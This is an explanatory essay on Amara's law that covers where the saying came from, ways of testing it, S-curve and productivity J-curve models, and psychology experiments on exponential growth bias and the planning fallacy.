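# Do people overestimate technological change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run?

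## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Amara's law is the saying that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an American engineer and long-time president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California.

Amara's law claims that forecasts about the near future predict more change, or an earlier date, than occurs, and that forecasts about the distant future predict less change, or a later date, than occurs. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a forecaster who always expects too much supports the first claim and contradicts the second. For the law to hold, errors have to change from overestimates to underestimates as forecasts extend further into the future.

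### Where the saying comes from

The standard wording is a single sentence, according to which people usually overestimate a technology's "effect" over the short run and underestimate it over the long run. None of the three accounts discussed here identifies a text in which Amara wrote this sentence. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague at the institute, opens with the sentence but gives no date or source for it. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* dates it to 1978, also without a source. The fullest account is second-hand, in a note from Paul Saffo that Matt Ridley added to *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, a column for *The Times*. Saffo, who worked under Amara for over a decade from 1984, guessed that the sentence first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. His only records were his own research journals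 from the mid-1980s, which he granted do not count as publication. He was also writing from memory and put Amara's death in the early 2000s, although Amara died on the last day of 2007, so his guess at the decade is weak evidence.

A similar claim does have a primary source, *Libraries of the Future* (1965), in which the American psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wrote of a "modern maxim" that people overestimate "what can be done in one year" and underestimate what can be done in "five or ten years". Licklider did not claim the maxim as his own, and his wording implies that it was already in circulation. His book came out thirteen years before Amara's version, if 1978 is the right date for Amara. Saffo thought that vaguer forms of the idea went back to the early 1900s, and that it had been a fixture of diffusion studies (research on how innovations spread) since Everett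 Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* in the early 1960s. He thought Amara's own contribution was to state the idea crisply and apply it to business forecasting. Amara considered it more an observation than a law and was uncomfortable having his name on it.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, changed the numbers, saying that people overestimate the next two years and underestimate the next ten. The quotation site WIST (2023) places the remark in the afterword to the 1996 edition of his book *The Road Ahead*, though a slightly different wording also circulates with a reference to the first chapter of the 1995 edition. Gates's own experience between the two editions does not fit the claim. In December 1995, weeks after the hardback came out, he turned Microsoft towards the internet, and he then spent months revising the book around it. He had expected too little over about a year, when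 his claim would suggest expecting too much. ECOticias' *Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft* (2026) reported him applying the claim, with the same two and ten years, to artificial intelligence.

### Several claims under one name

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column by the economist Shane Greenstein, treats the law as a bias of one group at one moment. Technologists looking at a prototype overlook both the ordinary frictions that will slow its adoption and the way its consequences will build on each other once people overcome those frictions. To test this reading, one would compare the near-term and long-term forecasts that the same people made at the same time. *The Perils of Prediction*, a book chapter on technology forecasting, states the same reading with dates. In 2010 people overestimate what new technology will do by 2015, and in 2040 they find that they underestimated how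 pervasive it would become.

Ridley instead describes swings in public mood. Excitement follows an invention, about ten years go by with little to show, and critics dismiss the technology as hype just as it is about to spread everywhere. On this account, the overestimate and the underestimate are made in different years, and often by different people. One of his examples is the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 forecast that by about 2005 the internet's economic impact would prove no greater than the fax machine's. That forecast was too low, so if seven years is the short run, it counts against the short-run half of the law. Ridley counts it in the law's favour because he places it in the slump after the first hype. Even on his reading the example is shaky, since internet shares were still rising in 1998.

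The mood reading is close to the "hype cycle", a diagram that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In it, expectations of a technology climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people find productive uses. Amara's law and the hype cycle are separate claims, although Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) gives one as another name for the other. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* notes that the hype cycle is mainly about how people perceive a technology. Enthusiasm in newspapers can rise and slump in years when careful written forecasts show no bias, and a forecaster can expect too much change in the next two years and too little in the next twenty without any change of mood.

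A forecast may also concern capability (what a technology can do), adoption (how widely people use it) or effect (what it changes in the economy or society). Amara's version uses the word "effect", while Licklider's is closer to capability. In Greenstein's account of digital music, MP3 compression solved the technical problem of moving songs across networks, and the file-sharing service Napster then demonstrated the demand. But the licences and payment systems for a lawful market did not exist, and streaming took roughly two more decades to reorganise how the industry makes and sells music. Someone forecasting at the start could have been right about capability but expected lawful adoption too early and the effect too late. Greenstein believes early forecasts usually get the technology right and the economics wrong, which would limit the law to adoption and effect.

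Many forecasters do not say whether they are predicting a device's invention or its widespread adoption. Slate's *In technology everything is always five to 10 years away* (2017) reviewed past predictions with that horizon and found that many confused the two, although Slate warned that its sample was too small for definite conclusions. Virtual reality, for example, had become a consumer product, as many had predicted, but a headset cost about $360 and most people could not afford one. Whether such a prediction came true depends on which meaning the scorer chooses.

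Another version, which doesn't mention technology, is about personal goals: people expect to get too much done in one year and too little in ten. Quotewise credits a form of it to the motivational speaker Tony Robbins, and Farnam Street lists Arthur C. Clarke and the management writer Peter Drucker among others credited with it. In this version, people are forecasting their own work. Someone who plans too much for one year may be misjudging their own effort, which is weak evidence about forecasts of an industry that thousands of firms will shape.

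### Why the horizons have to be fixed

Amara's wording gives no number of years for either run. Those who repeat the idea have supplied their own.

| Version | What people misjudge | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider's maxim | What can be done | 1 year | 5 or 10 years |
| Amara's law | The effect of a technology | No figure | No figure |
| Gates's version | What will happen | 2 years | 10 years |
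| Ridley | The impact of an innovation | First 10 years | 20 years |
| *The Perils of Prediction* | The impact and reach of new technology | 5 years | 30 years |
| Personal version | What one can achieve | 1 year | 10 years |

Licklider and Gates treat ten years as the long run, while Ridley treats it as the short run. Licklider's and Gates's versions of the claim therefore imply that ten-year forecasts underestimate technological change, while Ridley's implies that they overestimate it.

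Unless someone specifies how long the short run and the long run are, the saying fits almost any outcome. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 expects an invention to be in common use by 2010. If that happens in 2016, the forecast was too early, and a believer can call ten years the short run. If it happens in 2006, the forecast was too late, and the believer can call ten years the long run. If it still has not happened, the believer can say the long run has not arrived yet. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, observed in MIT Technology Review's *The seven deadly sins of AI predictions* that an optimist can read the saying one way and a pessimist another.

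Ridley reasons that expectations must be about right at some point between the early disappointment and the later underestimate, and he puts that point at fifteen years. He offers this as a hunch, without data, and his first example does not fit it well. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* imagined a worldwide "cyberspace" in 1984, and by Ridley's account the idea looked somewhat overrated fifteen years later, when on his rule it should have looked about right. In another of his examples, Bill Clinton said when scientists announced the draft human genome in 2000 that it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation. Ten years later critics called genomics hype, although Clinton had been speaking of a time two generations away. Ridley's fifteen-year figure is at least specific enough to test, since a record of forecasts at ten and twenty years could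 show it to be wrong.

### Measuring the error

A few terms make the comparison exact.

- The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between its making and the date it speaks of. A forecast made in 2010 about 2015 has a horizon of five years.
- A *dated forecast* gives the year by which an event will happen, for example "surgeons will implant an artificial kidney by 2030".
- A *level forecast* gives the value that a quantity will have in a given year, for example "a battery will cost $80 in 2030".
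- The *signed timing error* is the year an event happened minus the year forecast. For an event forecast for 2000 that happened in 2004 it is +4, and the forecast was too fast. Had the event come in 1997, the error would be −3 and the forecast too slow.
- *Censoring* is the loss of information when an event has not yet happened. If someone forecast an event for 2020 and it had still not occurred in 2026, the error is at least +6, but nobody can compute its final size.

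Whether a level forecast that is too high overestimates the speed of change depends on whether the quantity was rising or falling. If a price was falling, a forecast above the actual price underestimated the speed of change, whereas if the number of users was growing, a forecast above the actual number overestimated it.

At short horizons, the average timing error will lean towards "too fast" even if forecasts are too slow just as often. A forecast that an event will happen in *h* years can be too slow by at most *h* years, because the event had not happened when the forecast was made, but there is no limit to how far it can be too fast. If two events are each forecast to happen in two years, and one happens a year early and the other thirty years late, the average error is 14.5 years too fast, even though one forecast erred in each direction. The median error, or the share of forecasts that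 err in each direction, is a safer guide.

Censoring can distort the result in either direction. Dropping every event that never happened removes forecasts that were too fast, so the rest look slower than the full set. A scorer who asks only about direction can keep these forecasts, because a forecast was too fast if its year has passed without the event, whatever the final error turns out to be. Including forecasts whose year is still ahead would bias the result towards the long-run half of the claim. In 2026, a forecast for 2040 can already have proved too slow, because the event came early, but it cannot yet have proved too fast.

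### What a fair test requires

The forecasts must have been recorded before the outcome. GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* quotes Gates's expectation, in the foreword to his book, that in ten years his correct predictions would seem obvious and his wrong ones humorous, and people who rely on memory will recall the humorous ones. A written record also shows whether a forecast was definite enough to score. Elon University records that Gates, in the 1995 edition, expected the "first manifestations" of an information highway in the United States by the millennium, "widespread effects" within a decade, and nearly everything in the book to be broadly available in developed countries within twenty years. The test needs forecasts like these, made by one person at several horizons, but two scorers could easily disagree about when effects became widespread. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies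 for a 20-30 Year Horizon (2018)* describes forecasts with a firmer criterion, the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, although the assessors seem to have relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached that level.

Whoever collects the forecasts must also choose them without regard to how they turned out. Discussions of Amara's law often cite the internet and digital music because those technologies succeeded, and a technology that failed can't be an example of underestimation. No method of selection can include forecasts that nobody made. *The Perils of Prediction* argues that forecasters forty years earlier had not underestimated the internet and the personal computer, because they had made no estimate of them. Without a forecast there is no timing error to measure, so a scored record may miss part of what people mean when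 they say the long run surprised everyone.

The last condition is to measure the direction of error separately at short and long horizons, with the boundary set before scoring begins. Forecasts must be grouped by the horizon the forecaster stated, not by how long the event took to arrive. Events that took a long time include many that forecasters had expected sooner, so grouping by outcome makes distant forecasts seem to predict events too early. *How predictable is technological progress? (2015)* applies a test of this kind to level forecasts, checking for bias at each horizon, but has fewer technologies and less data as the horizon lengthens. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, the overwhelming majority of technology forecasts look only three to five years ahead, and assessments of long-term accuracy hardly exist, so there is much less evidence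 on the long-run half of the claim than on the short-run half.

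## How a forecast can be too fast at first and too slow later

A single forecast can produce the change from too fast to too slow that Amara's law requires. If the use of a technology grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, a forecast of steady growth can be too high in its early years and too low in its later ones.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same proportion in every period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles each year reaches 1,024 after ten years, and half of that total is added in the last year.

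The number of people using a product cannot grow like this for long, because the supply of new users runs out. An S-curve adds a ceiling. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes the most common form, logistic growth, with two parameters: a relative growth rate *r* and a capacity *K*, which is the highest value the quantity can reach. If *N* is the number of users, it grows at the rate

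dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when *N* reaches half of *K*, and it slows after that. Solving the equation gives

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

where *m* is the midpoint, the year in which *N* reaches half of *K*. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) fits this formula to the number of battery-electric cars, with the whole passenger-car fleet as the ceiling.

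Nearly all modern theories of adoption include an S-curve, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), but they give different causes for it. In Everett Rogers's explanation, as described in Communications of the ACM, early adopters are quick to try something new, while the majority wait until it is widespread and reliable. Adoption dates form a bell curve, and its running total is an S-curve. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) describes another possible cause, the information cascade. Early users spend time trying out competing versions, and once they settle on one, everyone else copies them.

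### Where a straight line crosses the curve

Suppose the share of households using a new device follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, a growth rate of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 12. Adoption in year *t* is then 100/(1 + exp(−0.5(t − 12))) per cent. In year 0, a forecaster predicts that adoption will rise by 3 percentage points a year, so the forecast for year *t* is 3*t* per cent.

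At five years the forecast is 15%, but actual adoption is 2.9%. At ten years the forecast is 30% and actual adoption is 26.9%. At fifteen years the forecast is 45%, but 82% of households have the device. The forecast is too fast until the lines cross at about 10.4 years, then too slow until year 33, when its straight line reaches 100%. Actual adoption passes 99% in year 21.

The timing errors reverse in the same way. The device reaches 15% of households about three and a half years later than forecast but reaches 60% about seven years earlier.

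The crossing point depends on the midpoint of the S-curve. Every row of the table uses the same forecast, and only the midpoint changes.

| Midpoint of actual adoption | Actual at 5 years (forecast 15%) | Actual at 10 years (forecast 30%) | Actual at 15 years (forecast 45%) | Forecast becomes too slow after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 18.2% | 73.1% | 97.1% | 4.0 years |
| Year 12 | 2.9% | 26.9% | 81.8% | 10.4 years |
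| Year 20 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 21.1 years |

The lines also cross once near the start, when both are close to zero. With the midpoint in year 20, the ten-year forecast is far too fast, at 30% when fewer than 1% of households have the device. With the midpoint in year 8, the same forecast is far too slow. The pattern in Amara's law is therefore mathematically possible, but the error need not change direction at ten years, or at Ridley's fifteen.

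How long a forecast stays too fast also depends on its slope. For the curve with its midpoint in year 12, a forecast of 1 percentage point a year becomes too slow after just under seven years, while a forecast of 5 points a year stays too fast for more than thirteen. A forecast of 10 points a year reaches 100% in year 10 and never becomes too slow.

People's habit of thinking in straight lines would, by itself, produce only the long-run half of Amara's law. In year 0 of the example, adoption is 0.25% and rising by about 0.12 points a year. A forecaster who simply projected that rate would expect about 1.5% after ten years, and would be too slow from the beginning. The forecast of 3 points a year is too fast at first because it assumes a rate about 24 times the year 0 rate. So the forecaster has to make two mistakes, expecting the technology to take off at once and failing to foresee how much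 its growth will accelerate. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people underestimate growth of this kind, but even clear evidence that they do would not explain the short-run half.

An exponential forecast of an S-curve errs in the opposite order, too low at first and too high later. Suppose the forecaster starts from the correct 0.25% and expects adoption to grow by 49% a year, when it is growing by about 65% at first. The forecast is 1.8% at five years and 13.5% at ten, both too low. At fifteen years it is almost 100%, when the actual figure is 82%, and at twenty years it is an impossible 737%. If the forecaster gets the initial growth rate right, the forecast is nearly perfect at five years, too high at ten (37%) and impossible at fifteen (448%). People who have learned that technology grows exponentially but forget about the ceiling on adoption will therefore tend to make errors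 that contradict Amara's law.

### Why early data do not settle the matter

Forecasters could avoid all these errors if they could tell early on where the midpoint and the ceiling lay. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier tested whether this is possible, using data that followed an S-curve more exactly than real data usually do. She generated points from an S-curve, added random errors, and looked for the best-fitting S-curve as more points came in. The estimated curve was very inaccurate during the exponential phase and still wrong in the middle, when growth was roughly steady and more than 40 points were available. It became accurate only once the data began to level off.

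*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares several S-curves, also called sigmoids, that begin with the same value and slope and differ only in how soon the brake on growth takes hold. The curves behave very similarly at first but end up far apart. They are hard to predict because early observations contain little information about the brake, which has hardly begun to act. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes that the fitted curve is least certain in the early phase of a technology, when an accurate forecast would be most useful.

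A 2026 dispute about AI capabilities is an example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a chart of each model's "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete on its own half the time. METR had fitted an exponential trend to the chart. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve instead and projected a plateau in the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* then pointed out that the next model released had departed from a projection of this kind. It argued that every exponential eventually flattens, but not necessarily when someone is analysing it. One new model is not enough to show that growth will stay exponential, but it does suggest that the earlier data were not enough to locate the point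 where growth would start to slow.

### Friction and accumulation

An S-curve describes the pattern but doesn't explain why the start is slow or why so much change follows. In his Digitopoly column, Greenstein offers an economic cause for each.

He attributes the slow start to friction. Most users work in organisations whose departments have their own budgets and priorities. Even a product that is plainly better in isolation has to go through procurement, compatibility checks and training, and people have to change how they are used to working. Engineers in the laboratory rarely see these obstacles. One of his examples is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but a coloured overlay they could show to patients was the feature that persuaded them to use the product, because many patients were leaving with a diagnosis and no treatment. VideaHealth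 learned this only by working with dentists.

Friction can also be legal, or come from the lack of some other invention. In digital music, Greenstein credits part of the solution to a new audio format, AAC. Standards bodies defined it, and other organisations pooled its patents under standard licence terms. Apple could then build the iPod and iTunes on a format with predictable licensing costs.

Greenstein attributes long-run underestimates to the way changes accumulate. After 1995, hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented with the internet in parallel, dropping what failed and copying what worked. Broadband and 4G then made new kinds of business possible, which changed what customers expected. He argues that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because the necessary knowledge did not exist in any one place. A forecaster who adds up the effects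 of the uses visible at the start leaves out the effects of combining them with later inventions.

The argument about friction explains why forecasts would be too fast at first, provided that forecasters do overlook the obstacles. The argument about accumulation is a weaker explanation of why they would be too slow later. If the later combinations are truly unforeseeable, a forecaster could allow too much for them as easily as too little. Some will also reduce a technology's effect, for example when a rival makes it obsolete. The argument explains why forecasters would underestimate the long run only if they leave out unforeseen uses, and if those uses add more than the failure of expected ones takes away. We cannot tell how often that happens from Greenstein's two examples of success, the internet and digital music.

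### The productivity J-curve

Economists have a more formal account of why the benefits of general purpose technologies arrive late. These technologies, such as steam power and computers, spread through the whole economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that one should expect this, because firms must first invest in things that statisticians do not measure. Redesigning factories for electricity, for example, took a generation.

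Their example is a firm that wants customers to order online. With invented figures, it works as follows.

1. The firm has 100 workers and sells $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten workers to building the ordering system and teaching customers to use it, and sales fall to $9 million.
2. Statisticians see the same number of workers and lower sales, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have in fact produced something valuable, in the form of software, new routines and trained customers, but the accounts do not record it as output.
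3. The system is finished. The ten workers go back to making goods, and with the system in place the firm sells $11 million.
4. Measured productivity rises by 22% from its low point. This exaggerates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on an asset that nobody counted when the firm built it.

Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, like a letter J. For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues work with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The gap for each type of capital is

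true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the full value a firm creates for each dollar of recorded investment, so λ/z − 1 is the unrecorded part. The term zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and the capital stock.

Suppose firms create two dollars of unrecorded value for each dollar of recorded investment, and recorded investment is 1% of output. If investment is growing by 30% a year and the capital stock by 10%, measured productivity growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. Later, when investment grows by only 5% and the capital stock by 15%, measured productivity growth is 0.2 points too high. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

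Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting the unmeasured investment tied to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. They infer the value of unmeasured assets from firms' stock-market prices, so the estimate would be too high if investors had overvalued technology companies.

The J-curve explains why a forecast of a quick jump in measured productivity will be too fast, even if adoption runs exactly to schedule. It produces a forecast that is too slow only if someone takes the figures from the dip at face value and projects them forward, which means making a new forecast some years after the first. The J-curve therefore fits Ridley's version of Amara's law, in which opinion swings from excitement to disappointment, better than Greenstein's, in which the same people make both errors at the start.

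The dip may also be a real loss. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A method designed to isolate AI's effect estimated a loss of about 44%, but this applies to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers do not consider it typical. Stocks of half-finished goods rose. Older plants suffered most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had previously worked well.

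Among businesses that survived, early adopters then grew faster on average, but this result excludes any that failed because of the dip. McElheran and colleagues could not determine when gains overtook losses. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI requires "systemic change", which introduces friction, particularly in established firms. To that extent, her explanation is the same as Greenstein's.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The evidence was that the economy kept growing even though a revision cut the year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, still saw no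 sign of AI in the employment, productivity or inflation figures, and thought a J-curve possible but unproven. Brynjolfsson said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

Weak productivity can be read as the curve's dip and strong productivity as its rise, so either result fits the curve unless someone says in advance when it should turn. Weak productivity could also mean that the technology is less useful than people hoped, a simpler explanation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in 2018.

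### What promoters gain from early dates

Friction and unmeasured investment mislead honest forecasters, but some forecasters also have a reason to name an early date whatever they believe. A founder raising money needs investors to expect a return within the life of their fund, and a researcher applying for a grant competes with others who promise results sooner. A journalist is more likely to report a breakthrough expected in five years than one expected in forty. If the breakthrough doesn't arrive on time, the promoter may already have the money, and few people check old forecasts.

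This argument rests on reasoning about motives, and it has limits. A company whose product the new technology would replace gains from a late forecast, and an engineer who will have to meet a deadline also has reason to be cautious. The incentive to name an early date should also weaken for more distant forecasts, because investors care little whether something arrives in thirty years or forty. That would make distant forecasts less biased towards early dates, but it wouldn't explain why they would be too slow.

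### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could apply to the same forecast, but they predict different patterns in the record of past forecasts.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast of an S-curve | The error depends on the method: straight-line forecasts can change from too fast to too slow, while exponential forecasts of the same technology do not |
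| Friction and accumulation | Forecasts of capability are about right while the same people's forecasts of adoption are too fast, and the short-run error is small for products that users can take up without reorganising their work |
| Productivity J-curve | Forecasts of adoption can be accurate while forecasts of measured productivity are too fast, and counting unmeasured investment shrinks the error |
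| Promoters' incentives | People who gain from an early date forecast earlier than equally well-informed people who do not |

Friction and incentives are the hardest explanations to separate, because the technologists who overlook procurement and training are often also raising money. An engineer who has never thought about hospital purchasing rules may announce the same date as a founder who knows them well but leaves them out of the pitch. It would help to compare the date the founder gives investors with the date the founder would privately bet on, but public records usually contain only the announcement.

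## Experiments on how people judge growth, delay and change

A forecaster who makes the errors Amara's law describes expects a technology to take off too soon, then fails to foresee how much its growth will accelerate. Psychologists have studied similar errors separately, in tasks that have little to do with technology. The first error resembles the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The second resembles exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat accelerating growth as if it were steady. In a third set of experiments, psychologists tested whether people underestimate how much they themselves will change in ten years.

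### Exponential growth bias

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked what the index would be five years later if nothing stopped the growth. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, and the correct answer is 22,026. Ninety per cent of the answers were less than half of that, and it was not unusual for two-thirds to be less than a tenth. Explaining exponential growth to people beforehand did not improve their answers.

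Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe these answers with a simple model. If a series follows *e^(bx)*, the true value is multiplied by *e^b* each year. People answer as if the multiplier were

α*e*^(β*b*)

where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution example *b* is 1, so with β at 0.20 and α at 1 the multiplier is 1.22 instead of 2.72. Five more years then take the index from 148 to about 400.

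Timmers and Wagenaar also found that the error depends on how the same growth is expressed. They gave 35 Utrecht students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the correct answer five years later is 3. About a quarter of the students now gave accurate predictions. Students who had to say when a series would reach a given level did better still. The correct year was always 1980, five years after the last figure, and the upper quartile of their answers was 1980 or 1982. If these results carry over to technology, people should forecast the falling price of a computation better than the rising number of computations a dollar buys, and forecasts of when a technology will reach a given level may contain less of this bias than forecasts of the level it will reach by a given date.

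Wagenaar and Timmers found that people did not estimate exponential growth better when they saw more data. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, they showed 128 Leiden students the same rise from 3 to 148 with three, five or seven data points. Estimates from three points were about three times as high as those from seven, and therefore more accurate. They suggest that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when there are more numbers in between. The psychologist Gregory Jones had proposed that people instead fit a simple curve such as a quadratic, which would make their estimates rise with more data. The experiment contradicts that prediction, although Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, later argued that his model fitted another researcher's results on inflation better. Both sides accept that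 people's estimates are too low.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment, a seminal and still widely cited study, "seriously flawed" and treats it as a case of experienced researchers themselves underestimating exponential dynamics. His criticism is a reason not to rely on the experiment's exact percentages. The bias itself has much more support, because other researchers have since found it with different tasks and different people. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy.

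The bias also appears in decisions about money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which people estimated the total they would repay on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. Suppose someone answers $1,200. The $200 charge looks like 20% interest, but the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, so the true annual rate is about 35%. Households that underestimated the rate more also borrowed more and saved less, after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that these households also held a smaller share of their portfolios in stocks and had lower net worth. These are correlations, so an unmeasured trait could explain both the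 answers and the debts.

Only the research on retirement savings covers a period as long as the long run in Amara's law. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Someone who saves $1,000 a year at 7% interest would have about $41,000 after 20 years. Straight-line growth would bring that to $82,000 after 40 years, but the actual balance would be about $200,000.

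### Correcting the bias

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study how people judge exponential growth that many people were following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

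This resembles Amara's law, but people were estimating the past. Estimates that rise too slowly but are about right in the middle will be too high at the start and too low at the end. A forecaster normally starts from a known present value, so a forecast that rises too slowly is too low throughout.

In the second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a constant pace. Those participants' estimates followed the actual curve more closely. In the third, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and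 Ettensperger, 2021) reports a similarly strong bias among German students in November 2020, which a simple educational intervention also reduced.

Intermediate steps did not help in Wagenaar's earlier experiments, where people applied the same low multiplier at every step. They may have helped in the experiments by Lammers and colleagues because participants were given the doubling time and the steps matched it, so they only had to double a number at each step.

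Other results also suggest that doubling times help. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described the same epidemics to some people by daily growth rate and to others by doubling time. The answers for 30 days of growth were as follows.

| Epidemic | Median answer, told the growth rate | Correct answer | Median answer, told the doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
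| Slow (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | 5,000 | 12,923 | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Fast (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | 15,000 | 999,253 | 256,000 | 997,376 |

When growth was described by its doubling time, the share of people who showed the bias fell from 65% to 41% for the slow epidemic and from 90% to 67% for the fast one. Engineers often describe progress in computing by its doubling time, so they may be less biased than people who hear an annual percentage.

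People were even worse at judging the effect of a change in the growth rate. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a country would avoid by slowing the epidemic from 26% to 9% a day. The median answer was 8,600, while the correct answer was 986,330. Most people's answers were smaller than the difference between their own estimates for the fast and slow epidemics. Technology forecasters face a similar problem when a new obstacle slows rapid growth.

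Changing the axis of a graph can turn underestimates of exponential growth into overestimates. On a logarithmic axis, each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people underestimated growth most on ordinary axes at an advanced stage of an epidemic, and came near the correct values on logarithmic ones. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth on an ordinary axis but overestimated it on a logarithmic one. They also misread the small marks on the logarithmic axis, as if the values between them rose in equal steps.

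Someone who has overcome the bias can still make a bad forecast. In the third experiment by Lammers and colleagues, five doublings in 15 days would have multiplied cases by 32. Confirmed US cases rose from about 190,000 at the end of March 2020 to about 640,000 fifteen days later, a little over three times as many, as people stayed at home and the spread slowed. A forecaster who assumed at the end of March that the doubling would continue would have predicted far too many cases, even with perfect arithmetic.

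### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in the 1970s for predictions that resemble a best case even when the forecaster knows that similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses when they expected to finish, and when they would finish if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

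| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| Worst case | 48.6 |
| Actual | 55.5 |

On average, the students finished their theses about three weeks later than they had predicted, and a week later than their own worst-case forecast. Only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted, so most of the forecasts were too early, and the average delay was not due only to a few very late theses.

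In another experiment, people thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. They talked mainly about their plans and seldom about how long earlier tasks had taken. Buehler and colleagues then asked some people to recall their past experience and connect it explicitly with the task ahead, and these people's predictions were no longer too optimistic. Recalling the past without making that connection was not enough, because people tended to blame earlier delays on outside events they did not expect to happen again.

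People who predicted when someone else would finish an assignment made the opposite error, expecting it to take longer than it did. They relied more on that person's past record than people predicting for themselves relied on their own, and they had no plan of their own to imagine going well.

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed a different cause. They argued that people do consult their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were, so their predictions are also too short. If they are right, a written record of how long earlier projects took should help more than telling people to think back.

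### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson named the third error in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. People of every age believed they had changed a good deal in the past ten years but would change relatively little in the next ten.

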